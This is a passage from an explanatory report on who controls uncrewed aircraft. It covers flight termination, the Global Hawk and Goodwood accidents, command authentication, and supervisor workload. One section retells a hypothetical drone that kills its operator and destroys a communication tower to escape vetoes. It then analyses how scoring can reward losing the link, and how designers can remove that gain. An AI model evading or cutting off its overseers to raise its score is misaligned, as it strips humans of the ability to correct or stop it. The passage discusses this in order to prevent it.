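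The ground station also needs to track when its right to control the aircraft ends. Suppose a renewal grants five seconds of control from the moment the aircraft receives it, and messages take a quarter of a second each way. The grant expires 5.25 seconds after the station sends the renewal. If the console counts five seconds from the acknowledgement, the crew will believe they have control until 5.5 seconds, when the aircraft may already be following someone else's commands. Counting from the moment of sending is safer because the count ends at 5 seconds, before the grant expires.

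A grant of control that expires unless renewed handles a holder that stops responding. It does not handle a holder that keeps renewing while sending wrong commands, or one whose console has frozen while another program sends the renewals. The software that displays the aircraft's data and accepts the pilot's inputs should therefore also send the renewals, so that they stop if the console freezes. If the crew is still connected but mistaken, someone needs the power to revoke the grant early, which restores fixed priority at least for the revoke command.

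### A separate path for ending the flight

When nobody can bring an aircraft back under control, someone may have to end the flight before the aircraft reaches people. Flight termination can mean stopping the engine, opening a parachute or setting the control surfaces for a steep fall. Unlike an emergency landing, which is meant to save the aircraft, termination sacrifices it to protect others.

The Range Commanders Council, which sets common standards for American test ranges, describes the usual equipment in *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study Phase I* (2002). The aircraft carries receivers, typically two, that are used only for termination and have their own power. A safety officer on the ground sends the command through powerful transmitters. At some ranges, the receiver passes the command to the aircraft's flight control system, which starts a programmed landing. This method is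 gentler, but it makes termination depend on a system that may have caused the emergency.

Flight termination should be independent of the ordinary controls because the fault that makes it necessary may also have disabled them. On the Malloy T005, the main controller could not end the flight, but a backup controller could. Suppose aircraft fly out of control on ten of every 10,000 flights. If termination uses the ordinary link, and that link has failed in half of these cases, five aircraft cannot be stopped. With a separate path that fails 1% of the time, the number would fall to 0.1 on average.

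But the separate receiver can also bring down a healthy aircraft. If it does so once in 10,000 flights, the operator loses one good aircraft for every 4.9 escapes prevented. Near a town this is an excellent bargain. Over an empty desert it may not be. Using the same invented figures, a second receiver changes the balance in a way that depends on the wiring:

| Arrangement | Fails when someone orders termination | Terminates by mistake |
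|---|---|---|
| One receiver | 1 time in 100 | 1 flight in 10,000 |
| Two receivers, either can act | 1 time in 10,000 | 1 flight in 5,000 |
| Two receivers, both must agree | About 1 time in 50 | 1 flight in 100 million |

The last figure depends on the receivers making their mistakes independently, but a valid command from the wrong transmitter reaches both receivers, and both accept it.

In some systems, the ground constantly transmits a check signal, and the receiver also terminates the flight if that signal stops. This protects people if the termination transmitter fails, but it also means that a long radio gap will crash the aircraft.

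Rocket operators have gone further and moved the decision to destroy a rocket on board. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* reports that, after allowing for the time a destruct command takes to send, a safety officer had only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide. It gives 2025 as the year automatic termination units become mandatory at US federal launch sites. A stray radio command cannot trigger a unit that doesn't accept radio commands, but false position data can, as with the on-board monitors described earlier.

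### Global Hawk, 29 March 1999

The Air Force Center for Systems Engineering's *Global Hawk Systems Engineering Case Study* describes how a termination command brought down the second Global Hawk. The aircraft had taken off from Edwards Air Force Base, California, on a Monday to repeat a mission that its crew had abandoned the previous Friday. As it climbed past 40,000 feet, it rolled onto its back, shut down its engine and locked its controls for a spiralling fall. Nobody could stop it because the design had no way to cancel a termination command.

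Mark Thompson of *Time* magazine reported that the aircraft also erased its classified data on the way down. It hit the ground at the China Lake test range without injuring anyone. The loss came to about $45 million and included the programme's only complete set of sensors.

The aircraft had obeyed a real termination command meant for a test. Drezner and Leonard's *Innovative Development* (2002), a study for the RAND Corporation, explains that staff at the Nellis range in Nevada were checking the termination code for an upcoming Global Hawk exercise and did not know that a Global Hawk was flying. Air Force rules required frequency coordination only within each training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in different areas. That was adequate for low-flying aircraft, but from 41,000 feet the geometric horizon is about 399 km away, so one aircraft could receive signals from transmitters in both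 areas.

People also disagreed about who should have warned whom. The accident report found that the contractor, Ryan, had not followed the notification procedure for the new date. Some participants told Drezner and Leonard that Ryan had informed the right office at Edwards, but that the person who normally coordinated frequencies there was on leave. An Air Force lawyer said that no one was to blame, according to Associated Press' *Test signal caused crash of spy aircraft* (1999). Even if no individual was at fault, the coordination system surely was, because one person's absence could make it fail.

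**Where accounts of the signal differ**

Guy Norris reported that the manufacturer said the signal came from a test of another remotely operated vehicle, more than 250 km away. Flight International later attributed it to a transmitter at Nellis that staff were testing for Global Hawk flights the following month. Drezner and Leonard agree with the later version, as does Thompson, and it also explains why the signal had the right code.

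The accounts conflict more seriously over the signal from Edwards. According to Norris's article, the aircraft briefly lost a protective signal while banking. The Air Force lawyer said the aircraft flew so high that it lost the Edwards signal and picked up the next strongest, from Nellis. Flight International reported that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating during the flight.

Height alone is a weak explanation. Norris puts the aircraft about 75 km from Edwards, where it was far above the horizon. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so with equal transmitters and antennas the signal from Edwards would have been

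(250 / 75)² ≈ 11 times

as strong as one from 250 km away. A wing between the antenna and the ground could have blocked it, and a silent transmitter would account for its absence more simply. Both can't be true, since an aircraft cannot lose a signal that nobody is sending.

Flight termination systems usually require a separate arm command to guard against an accidental button press. This did not help in this case. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999) records that the aircraft received both the arm and the destruct commands. A proper test of the system includes both commands, so the arm command does not protect an aircraft that receives the test signals.

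Global Hawk had its own termination system in addition to the independent one that responded to Nellis. According to the Air Force Center for Systems Engineering, the programme had planned to stop carrying the independent system after this flight. Engineers then removed it permanently, and flights resumed on 18 May. The Air Force also changed its procedures for coordinating frequencies.

### Goodwood, 4 July 2019

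Twenty years later, an Alauda Airspeeder Mk II in southern England kept flying when its crew tried to end the flight. The aircraft was a 95 kg electric multirotor, three metres long, and a scale version of a planned racing aircraft. Its makers were demonstrating it to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome. AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) reports that it levelled off without a command about 65 seconds after take-off. The pilot told the colleague beside him, who tried the "kill switch", but it had no effect.

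The aircraft climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then its battery ran down and it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, injuring nobody. The wind was light, and a stronger wind could have carried the aircraft over Chichester.

The aircraft had no satellite positioning and could not return home by itself. If it lost its control link, it would level itself and hold the last throttle setting. Since it was climbing when it lost control, it kept climbing. The only remaining way to stop it was the kill switch, which had its own battery, radio frequency and ground transmitter.

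That separation was incomplete. The kill switch cut power to the flight controller by opening a relay, an electrically operated switch. The company had wired the relay to stay closed unless the kill switch acted, so a flat battery, a loose wire or a lost signal in the kill switch would leave the aircraft flying. The company intended this so that a fault in the safety device would not destroy a healthy aircraft. With the opposite wiring, a kill switch that lost power would have cut the motors. The AAIB considered a crash inside the cleared display area more acceptable than letting such a large aircraft fly away.

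The crew also could not tell that the kill switch had failed until they needed it, because its radio link was one-way. They had tested the switch successfully before take-off, but they had surveyed radio coverage only for the main link, and with the control box outside the aluminium airframe that might have shielded it. By contrast, the receivers in the Range Commanders Council's study send the safety officer their signal strength and the commands they have received throughout the flight. Such information might have prompted the Goodwood crew to land while they still had control.

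It is still unknown what failed, because the aircraft carried no flight recorder. The kill switch's relay and a power lead had come off the circuit board, and the switch worked repeatedly once investigators reattached them. They may have come off in the crash or failed in flight. The company had taken the control box from another aircraft after a hard landing the day before. After its own investigation, the company blamed a frequency conflict, probably caused by incorrect radio settings.

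The AAIB concluded that cutting the power automatically on loss of the link would have been safer. The company's procedure was to warn the spotters, try to reconnect, and then tell a colleague to cut the power by typing a command into a laptop. There was no time for these steps. At the permitted speed of 11 metres a second and height of 20 metres, an aircraft leaving the display area towards the spectators would fall within the 45-metre buffer only if someone cut the power within 2.1 seconds.

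Even an automatic cut depended on the pilot keeping to the speed limit. Video showed the aircraft reaching 25 metres a second. At that speed, it would travel about 50 metres horizontally while falling from a height of 20 metres. It also flew inside the buffer on some passes, and the buffer's near edge was only 30 metres from the viewing platform.

### Checking who sent a command

Authentication addresses the problem at Nellis, where the wrong people could terminate a flight, rather than the one at Goodwood, where those entitled to do so could not. It checks that a command comes from a sender entitled to give it and has not changed on the way. In a common method, the ground station and the aircraft share a secret number, called a key. The station uses the key and the command to calculate a short code, which it sends with the command. The aircraft repeats the calculation and rejects the command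 if the codes differ.

Encryption is a separate protection that hides a message's contents from anyone without the key. A system can use both, but neither shows whether the command is a good idea.

The Global Hawk accident led the Air Force to investigate encrypting termination commands. Tow and Arce (2008), in *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, describe the systems then in common use as "secure, but not encrypted". An accidental termination in the Strategic Target System programme in November 2001 strengthened the case for encryption. The Range Commanders Council proposed a digital message that would identify the range, the transmitter and the vehicle, and include a counter so that a receiver could recognise an old message. Encryption would protect these fields and the command.

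The identities may do more than the secrecy to prevent accidents like the one in 1999. A test message addressed to Nellis's own range and test receiver would have had no effect on an aircraft set up for Edwards. But if the Nellis staff had loaded the real aircraft's identity and key to make their test realistic, the encrypted system would still have ended the flight. The Council's existing rules for secure missions addressed this risk by requiring any test over the air to use a harmless test command.

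Development was slow. Tow (2011), in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, dates the first flight with production equipment, on the uncrewed aircraft Global Observer, to 9 July 2010, more than 11 years after the accident. By March 2011 the system had supported about 40 ground tests and 40 flights without a failure. At 95% confidence, 40 flights without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7% per flight. A flight that nobody needs to terminate also shows only that the system does not trigger when it shouldn't. An earlier demonstration, in which the system terminated a missile's flight, is better evidence that it acts when ordered.

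### When security locks out the backup

Securing a command can delay it. At Cape Canaveral, the Range Commanders Council recorded 262 milliseconds between the button press and the receiver's response in the ordinary mode, and 1,060 milliseconds in the secure mode for uncrewed vehicles. An aircraft flying at 60 metres a second travels 48 metres in the extra 0.8 seconds. These figures describe the older secure system, and a modern one is not necessarily as slow.

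The greater danger for a backup is that the aircraft may reject it. A spare ground station may hold an outdated key or a counter that no longer matches the aircraft's. The aircraft then cannot distinguish the station's crew from an intruder, even if they are qualified and urgently needed. The manufacturer suspected wrong keys in the March 2016 Predator crash, but the accident board could not confirm this.

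Suppose a large fleet needs a backup station 20 times a year and one station in 20 has the wrong key. On average, one rescue a year would then fail because the aircraft rejects the station's commands. If a check before take-off finds nine in ten of the wrong keys, this would happen only once every ten years. In a good check, the backup station sends the parked aircraft a harmless authenticated command over the link it would use in an emergency, and waits for the aircraft to confirm it. Comparing key numbers on a list would miss a damaged key or a faulty radio.

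The aircraft should still reject unauthenticated commands after its main station goes silent, because no legitimate crew can then correct a false order. It is better to give each station its own key, so that the aircraft can identify which station holds the current grant and the operator can cancel one station's key without disabling the others. A backup key might permit only a few commands, such as hold, return and land, so that a mistake with it does less harm.

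The keys must also stay valid until the aircraft lands. An aircraft that diverts, or circles for hours on its lost-link route, may still be in the air when a key expires at midnight, and a backup crew that makes contact will need a key the aircraft still accepts.

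## Who should prevail when ground and aircraft disagree

Authentication shows who sent a command, but a qualified crew with the right key can still send a bad one. Suppose a delivery drone begins to descend because its sensors have detected a helicopter ahead. The supervisor's screen doesn't show the helicopter, so she sees an unexplained descent and orders a climb. The drone's designers have to decide before it flies whether it will obey her or keep descending.

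One answer is that the ground should always be able to take over. The argument for it has four premises:

1. On-board software can fail without detecting its own failure.
2. People on the ground can recognise that it has failed.
3. A link will be available when this happens.
4. Taking over adds less risk than it removes.

The argument works only if all four hold for the same failure, and many failures satisfy some of them but not others.

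### Testing the case for the ground

An aircraft's software can fail without detecting it, as the Global Hawk's did in June 2017, and an on-board monitor will not catch every such fault. This is only weak support for letting the ground prevail, because ground stations also fail unnoticed. The crew who took over a Reaper in November 2015 using a badly calibrated throttle apparently had no warning before the aircraft went into reverse thrust. Undetected faults are a good reason to want a second check, but another on-board computer could provide it.

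Evidence on whether people recognise trouble is mixed. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) put pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company, in charge of simulated fleets. The pilots knew roughly when a new weather report would arrive, and the report was bad enough that they should have paused operations. A few had still not paused when the researchers questioned them minutes later, probably because they had not noticed the change. The report was a line of text, which is easier to miss than an aircraft turning the wrong way. But these were trained pilots in a one-hour session, and a supervisor late in an uneventful shift would probably do no better.

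People on the ground sometimes know things that no sensor on the aircraft could detect. A customer phones to say that children are playing on the landing spot, or a dispatcher realises that she loaded the wrong address. In these cases the aircraft is working correctly but doing the wrong thing. A fault inside the control system is much harder to judge from a screen, and by the time the fault becomes visible, the aircraft may have only seconds left.

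Link availability follows the same pattern, because an aircraft that goes out of control often loses its link too. So people are most likely to have a working link when they are best at recognising the mistake.

Whether a takeover reduces overall risk depends on what the ground crew does. An order to hover barely disturbs a healthy multirotor, but a change of consoles at Nogales stopped the engine of an aircraft that had been flying normally. Allowing takeovers also carries some risk even when no legitimate crew uses the option, because an intruder with a stolen key could also take control.

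Some invented figures show how the premises combine. Out of 100,000 flights, let 10 develop a dangerous fault that the on-board software misses. Supervisors recognise 60% of these in time, the link works in 70% of those cases, and a takeover then saves half of the aircraft:

10 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 2.1 aircraft saved.

Supervisors also intervene needlessly on one flight in 1,000, or 100 times. If they can only order a hover, and a needless hover destroys an aircraft once in 1,000 times, the fleet loses 0.1 aircraft. If they fly the aircraft manually, and a needless takeover destroys it once in 20 times, the fleet loses 5. Assuming both kinds of takeover save the same faulty aircraft, the hover-only policy saves a net two aircraft, while manual control loses a net total of about three.

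The four premises therefore support a general right to order a hold, a return or a landing, but not a right to steer by hand at any time.

### Letting the aircraft refuse

The opposite proposal is to let the aircraft reject commands that would endanger it. Its data are more recent than the supervisor's, and it can check a command against terrain, height and airspeed in a fraction of a second. The Guardrails monitor on the X-62 has already constrained an onboard pilot in a similar way. The aircraft at Nogales would not have lost its engine if it had rejected the command to close its fuel valve in flight.

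The main worry about letting the aircraft refuse orders from the ground is that, if its software is faulty, the one person who has noticed can no longer stop it. The worry is justified if the autonomous controller decides which orders to refuse, because the fault that steers the aircraft towards a hill may also make it reject the order to turn away. It is weaker if a small, separately checked monitor decides, because a fault in the controller does not change the monitor's rules.

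But a monitor can also be wrong. If the height sensor sticks at 40 metres while the aircraft is at 400, the monitor may reject every order to descend, including the order to land, until the battery runs out. Some orders are correct even though they look dangerous. Closing the fuel valve in flight is usually a disaster, but it may be the right response to an engine fire.

Both problems become much smaller if the aircraft responds to a doubtful command by asking for confirmation. It reports its reason, the supervisor checks that reason against another source, such as radar height, and the aircraft then obeys if the supervisor repeats the order and confirms it separately. Suppose a fleet receives 100,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous slips, and the monitor queries 18 of the slips and 100 good commands. If each query takes ten seconds, the good commands are delayed by about 17 minutes in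 total. If refusals were final, the aircraft would never carry out those 100 good commands, some of which might be urgent.

A final refusal of a ground command makes sense only when there is no time for a second message. If a climb ordered by the supervisor would make the aircraft hit a helicopter within two seconds, the aircraft should continue its descent and report the reason afterwards.

Designers also need to distinguish physical danger from broken rules. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that a panel of regulators noted that a pilot can traditionally break a rule if safety demands it. If an aircraft will not leave its approved area, the supervisor loses that option, even when the only empty field within reach is 50 metres outside the boundary. A warning is enough for most legal limits, but having the aircraft reject the command is easier to justify where the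 boundary marks a real hazard, such as the approach to a busy airport.

### Dividing authority by command and phase

Since the risk depends on the command, authority can depend on it too. Under divided authority, the ground may always order a landing or flight termination, but it may steer directly only in some phases of flight. One possible division for a large fixed-wing aircraft looks like this:

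| Phase | Orders the ground may give | Steering the ground may do |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off run | Stop, while enough runway remains | By direct radio, with a practised pilot |
| Climb and cruise | Hold, return, divert or land | Changes of heading, height and speed through the autopilot |
| Final approach | Abandon the landing | None by satellite; by direct radio only if the pilot was already flying |
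| On the ground after landing | Stop | Slow taxiing |

Termination remains available throughout. An order to land has to mean "land at the safest place within reach", because an aircraft that came straight down might land on a motorway.

The arrangement avoids most hand-flying over slow links while keeping the orders that supervisors can give safely. Its weakest point is the permanent right to terminate the flight. The pilot who mistakenly cut WK050's engine as it climbed away was using such a right. Requiring a second, deliberate action guards against this mistake, but an aircraft flying at 60 metres a second travels 120 metres during a two-second confirmation. Where there are houses just beyond the edge of a test range, the operator should allow for that distance when deciding how close to the edge the aircraft may fly.

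Dividing authority by flight phase also requires the aircraft to identify its phase correctly. If the authority to steer had depended on the touchdown signal in the WK031 and WK050 accidents, each aircraft would have applied the rules for the wrong phase at a critical moment. Orders to abandon a landing or end the flight should therefore work whatever phase the aircraft has calculated.

Crews must also know how authority is divided. The pilot of the Malloy T005 lost time because he did not know that his main controller could not end the flight in automatic mode. A console can prevent this confusion by showing only the commands the aircraft will accept at that moment.

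Despite these weaknesses, divided authority is the best of the three arrangements for most aircraft. The exception is a small drone close to a skilled pilot with a direct radio link, because the pilot can steer it quickly by hand and a mistake is likely to do less damage.

### When losing the link raises the score

Unlike the aircraft discussed so far, one with a learned controller can have a stake in the disagreement, in the sense that training adjusts the controller to score as highly as possible on some measure, and a human veto may lower that score. US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton told a story about this at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in 2023. In his story, a drone earns points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes forbids an attack. The drone kills the operator, who was "keeping it from accomplishing its objective", according to Jalopnik's *Colonel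 "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*. After the trainers deduct points for that, the drone destroys the communication tower that carries the operator's veto.

None of this happened, in flight or in simulation. Hamilton told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. PolitiFact quotes him as saying "We've never run that experiment". He added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The War Zone reports that he also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated".

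The story is therefore not evidence of how any existing drone behaves, but it is still useful as an argument about scoring. Suppose ten targets are worth 10 points each and the operator vetoes three. A drone that may attack unless it receives a veto scores 70 points with a working link and 100 without one, so it gains 30 points by losing the link.

Deducting 50 points for destroying the tower removes the gain on this mission. But on a mission with 20 targets and six vetoes, breaking the link gains 60 points, so destroying the tower would still leave the drone 10 points ahead. The drone could also break the link without losing any points, by flying behind a hill or banking its antenna away from the ground station. Designers would have to think of every such method and set the right deduction for each.

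It is much simpler to change what silence means. If the drone may attack only after receiving approval, it scores 70 points with the link and nothing without it. The design point is general: **losing the link must never let the controller score better on its goal.**

Meeting that condition takes care, because the ground can do more than veto a target. If the supervisor can recall the aircraft halfway through a survey, but the lost-link procedure lets it finish before going home, the controller scores better when the link fails just before the recall. Designers should therefore compare the score after a lost link with the score after the least favourable order the ground might have sent.

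One remedy is to freeze the score when the link fails, so that the controller keeps its points but cannot earn more. A recall or termination should freeze the score too. This works if the remaining flight could only have added points. But if a late delivery loses a point a minute, a freeze stops the losses, and a drone that is running late would gain from losing its link. The scoring must then still deduct points for the full delay. Setting the score to zero after every lost link would be a cruder way to remove the gain, and it could teach a survey drone to avoid every valley with weak coverage, even those it was supposed to survey.

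The same flaw can occur without weapons or anything resembling a plan. A delivery company's supervisors might hold one flight in 20 for traffic, which makes it late. Where the link is down, they cannot hold the aircraft, so it continues its planned flight and arrives on time. Other things being equal, the company's records will show 95% of flights on time in areas with good coverage and 100% in areas with none. Software that learns routes from these records will gradually send more aircraft through areas where supervisors cannot hold them.

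Before training starts, engineers can check whether the scoring rule gives the controller a higher score for losing its link. They can run pairs of simulated flights that differ only in whether the link fails just before the supervisor intervenes, and compare the scores. If the flights that lose the link score higher, the rule is faulty. Once the controller is in service, they can compare its rate of lost links with that of aircraft on fixed routes through the same area.

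### One supervisor and twenty aircraft

Authority to intervene is of little use to someone who has no time to exercise it. According to *GURU* (2026), current American rules for small drones bar one person from flying more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. Aptima's summary of the regulators' panel reports that European delivery and inspection flights typically have one person for four aircraft, and that some operators manage ten. The panel also heard of an approved light show in which two pilots flew 600 aircraft, with four observers and a project manager. Because a light show follows a script, its ratio is almost no help in judging how many delivery aircraft one person can oversee.

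Researchers estimate the limit with a measure called fan-out, which *FleetScape* (2026) describes as depending on activity time and interaction time. Activity time is how long an aircraft works usefully after an instruction, and interaction time is how long the person spends giving it. In its simplest form,

fan-out = activity time / interaction time.

An aircraft that flies for 20 minutes on one minute of attention has a fan-out of 20. A person supervising 20 such aircraft has no spare time, so a queue forms as soon as two need help at once. Fan-out is therefore the most aircraft one person can supervise when requests are perfectly spaced, and a safe number is lower.

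Adams and colleagues argue that the number of aircraft matters less than people assume. Six Wing pilots each supervised about 30 simulated aircraft in one session and an average of 76 in another, with a peak of 96. Sensors measured heart rate, eye movements, speech and muscle activity, from which the researchers estimated workload. The estimates showed no significant difference between the sessions and generally stayed in the normal range. A computer model had predicted overload in both. It assumed that workload grows with the logarithm of the number of aircraft *n*:

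workload = *a* × (1 + 0.5 ln *n*),

where *a* is the workload for a single aircraft. Going from 30 aircraft to 76 raises this figure by about 17%.

The study supports the conclusion that a person can watch a large, reliable fleet when few aircraft need individual help. The researchers go further and conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more aircraft harm a pilot's performance. That claim is too strong because every pilot flew the larger fleet second, so practice may have hidden some of the added difficulty. More importantly, the events in the study were crewed aircraft passing nearby and bad weather, and the expected response to the weather was to pause the whole operation, which dealt with all 76 aircraft in one action.

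A network outage is a different kind of event, because it can make every aircraft need help at once. Suppose a mobile network fails and leaves 20 delivery drones with only a slow satellite backup. Each needs one minute of attention, in which a supervisor reads its status, chooses a landing site, sends the order and checks the reply. If each drone can safely wait eight minutes for its new order, the result depends on how many supervisors are on duty:

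| Supervisors | Aircraft each | Mean wait before attention starts | Longest wait | Aircraft dealt with in 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9.5 minutes | 19 minutes | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.5 minutes | 9 minutes | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 20 |

At the typical European ratio of one to four, every aircraft gets help in time during this outage. At one to ten, four aircraft do not, and at one to twenty, twelve do not.

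Sorting the queue by urgency can help as much as adding staff. If five of the 20 drones have six minutes of spare battery and the rest have 25, a single supervisor who takes them in random order will on average reach only 1.5 of the five urgent ones in time. If the screen lists the urgent ones first, she finishes those after five minutes and the whole fleet after 20, so every drone gets its order in time.

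Moving work to a colleague helps less in an outage than when a single aircraft has a fault. In a NASA Langley Research Center procedure described in Aptima's summary, an "unhealthy" aircraft is passed to another operator so that one person can concentrate on it. That is sensible when one aircraft out of 20 has a fault, but when all 20 are affected, the colleagues have no healthy aircraft to look after and no spare time. Extra people can also cause confusion. Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told the panel that some operations had become more confused when they went from one operator to two without clearly defined roles.

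A group order, such as "everyone land", takes a minute in total. But if all 20 drones head for a depot with one landing pad, and each occupies the pad for a minute, they still have to queue in the air above the depot. Each drone therefore needs its own landing site, chosen before the outage.

The best solution is for most aircraft to need no attention. If the lost-link procedure deals with 18 of the 20, the supervisor can help the other two within two minutes. DARPA, the American defence research agency, tried a related approach in its CODE programme, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. According to *GURU*, some of the trials took place without communications or satellite positioning. Regulators should ask how many aircraft could need help at once, as well as how many one person can watch. A subgroup of the working group that met at Langley proposes adding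 the number of exceptions to the ratio of people to aircraft, and plans to simulate how exceptions accumulate.

### Who answers for the flight

If one of the twelve unattended drones in the outage injured someone, the supervisor would have had the right to command it but no time to do so. At the Langley meeting, Andy Lacher of NASA distinguished three ideas that help here. Authority is the power to give orders or make decisions, responsibility is the duty to complete an assigned task, and accountability is the obligation to answer for what happened. He argued that automation can hold some authority and responsibility, but only a person or an organisation can be accountable.

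Holding people accountable without giving them matching authority causes problems. The regulators discussed the "moral crumple zone", in which a person is blamed for the failure of a system they could hardly control. They concluded that accountability stays with whoever put the aircraft in the air and with the business that operates it. That is fairer than blaming the supervisor on duty during the outage, who probably did not choose how many aircraft each person had to supervise.

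**ICAO's rules for remote pilots** give final authority over an uncrewed aircraft to a person, the remote pilot-in-command. Under ICAO's Rules of the Air, the pilot-in-command holds that authority while in command and is responsible for the flight whether or not he or she is handling the controls. ICAO's licensing standards for remote pilots have applied since November 2022. If the link fails, the pilot remains responsible but can no longer exercise that authority. In practice, the pilot then answers mainly for earlier decisions, such as the route and the lost-link procedure.

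**The FAA's proposed Part 108** moves much of this responsibility to organisations. DroneXL quotes the agency's plan to shift duties "from individuals to organizations" as aircraft become more automated. The proposal, which Pilot Institute, a training company, also summarises, divides the work as follows:

| Role | Main duties | Direct control of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, usually a company | Holds the FAA permit or certificate and makes sure its staff meet the requirements | None |
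| Operations supervisor | Has final authority over the safe and secure operation of all the aircraft | None |
| Flight coordinator | Oversees flights and intervenes when necessary | Simple commands, such as changes of speed, altitude and heading |
| Manufacturer | Sets the operating limits and the number of aircraft per coordinator | None |

The FAA would review, case by case, plans to fly several drones at once. Coordinators would need five hours' experience on the make and model, and their controls could not include a stick, yoke or throttle.

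This is close to divided authority. The ban on control sticks drew strong objections. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's review of more than 3,000 public comments, reports the argument that the ban removes "the safety backstop of human intervention" and would ground operators who rely on skilled pilots. A counter-proposal published by DroneXL (2025) would keep the FAA's system for automated flights and add a category for low-risk flights in which a certificated remote pilot could steer by hand.

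The objection is valid for those skilled pilots, and the counter-proposal is a reasonable way to accommodate them. The objection is weaker as a general argument for manual control, because the proposal covers aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds (599 kg), and a coordinator with five hours' experience is unlikely to save one by flying it manually.

A more serious but less discussed gap is that the proposal requires a flight coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do. An aircraft that the FAA accepted without that requirement could fly with nobody watching it. The operations supervisor would still have final authority, but could not use it unless someone on duty could send orders to land or end the flight. The final rule could close this gap by requiring a named person with a tested means of sending both orders, whatever the manufacturer's instructions say.

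The roles in the final rule may differ from those in the table. Ryan reports that the rule has been with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, since 10 July 2026. The office was still reviewing it on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline.

**Uncrewed combat aircraft** can take commands from a pilot in another aircraft as well as from people on the ground. The US Air Force calls them collaborative combat aircraft and intends them to fly alongside crewed fighters. In a demonstration by the manufacturers over Nevada in October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet. In a 2026 test, a person on the ground sent orders to the autonomy software of the YFQ-42A, the type that crashed after take-off that April. Anduril says its competing YFQ-44A flies without an operator using a stick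 and throttle.

These demonstrations show who can send orders, but not whose orders prevail if the fighter pilot and the ground crew disagree. The fighter pilot is often close enough for a short, direct link and knows the immediate situation. But the ground crew can give the autonomous aircraft their full attention, while the pilot must also fly the fighter and possibly avoid an enemy.

Dividing authority by type of command would suit both the fighter pilot and the ground crew. The pilot could assign tasks and order the aircraft to hold or withdraw, and the crew could control launch, recovery and termination near the base. The aircraft would also need a rule for when one orders it to attack and the other orders it to withdraw. Obeying the more cautious order is usually safer, since the pilot can repeat an attack order after a mistaken withdrawal but cannot undo an attack. In combat, though,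 an aircraft that withdraws by mistake may leave the pilot unprotected.
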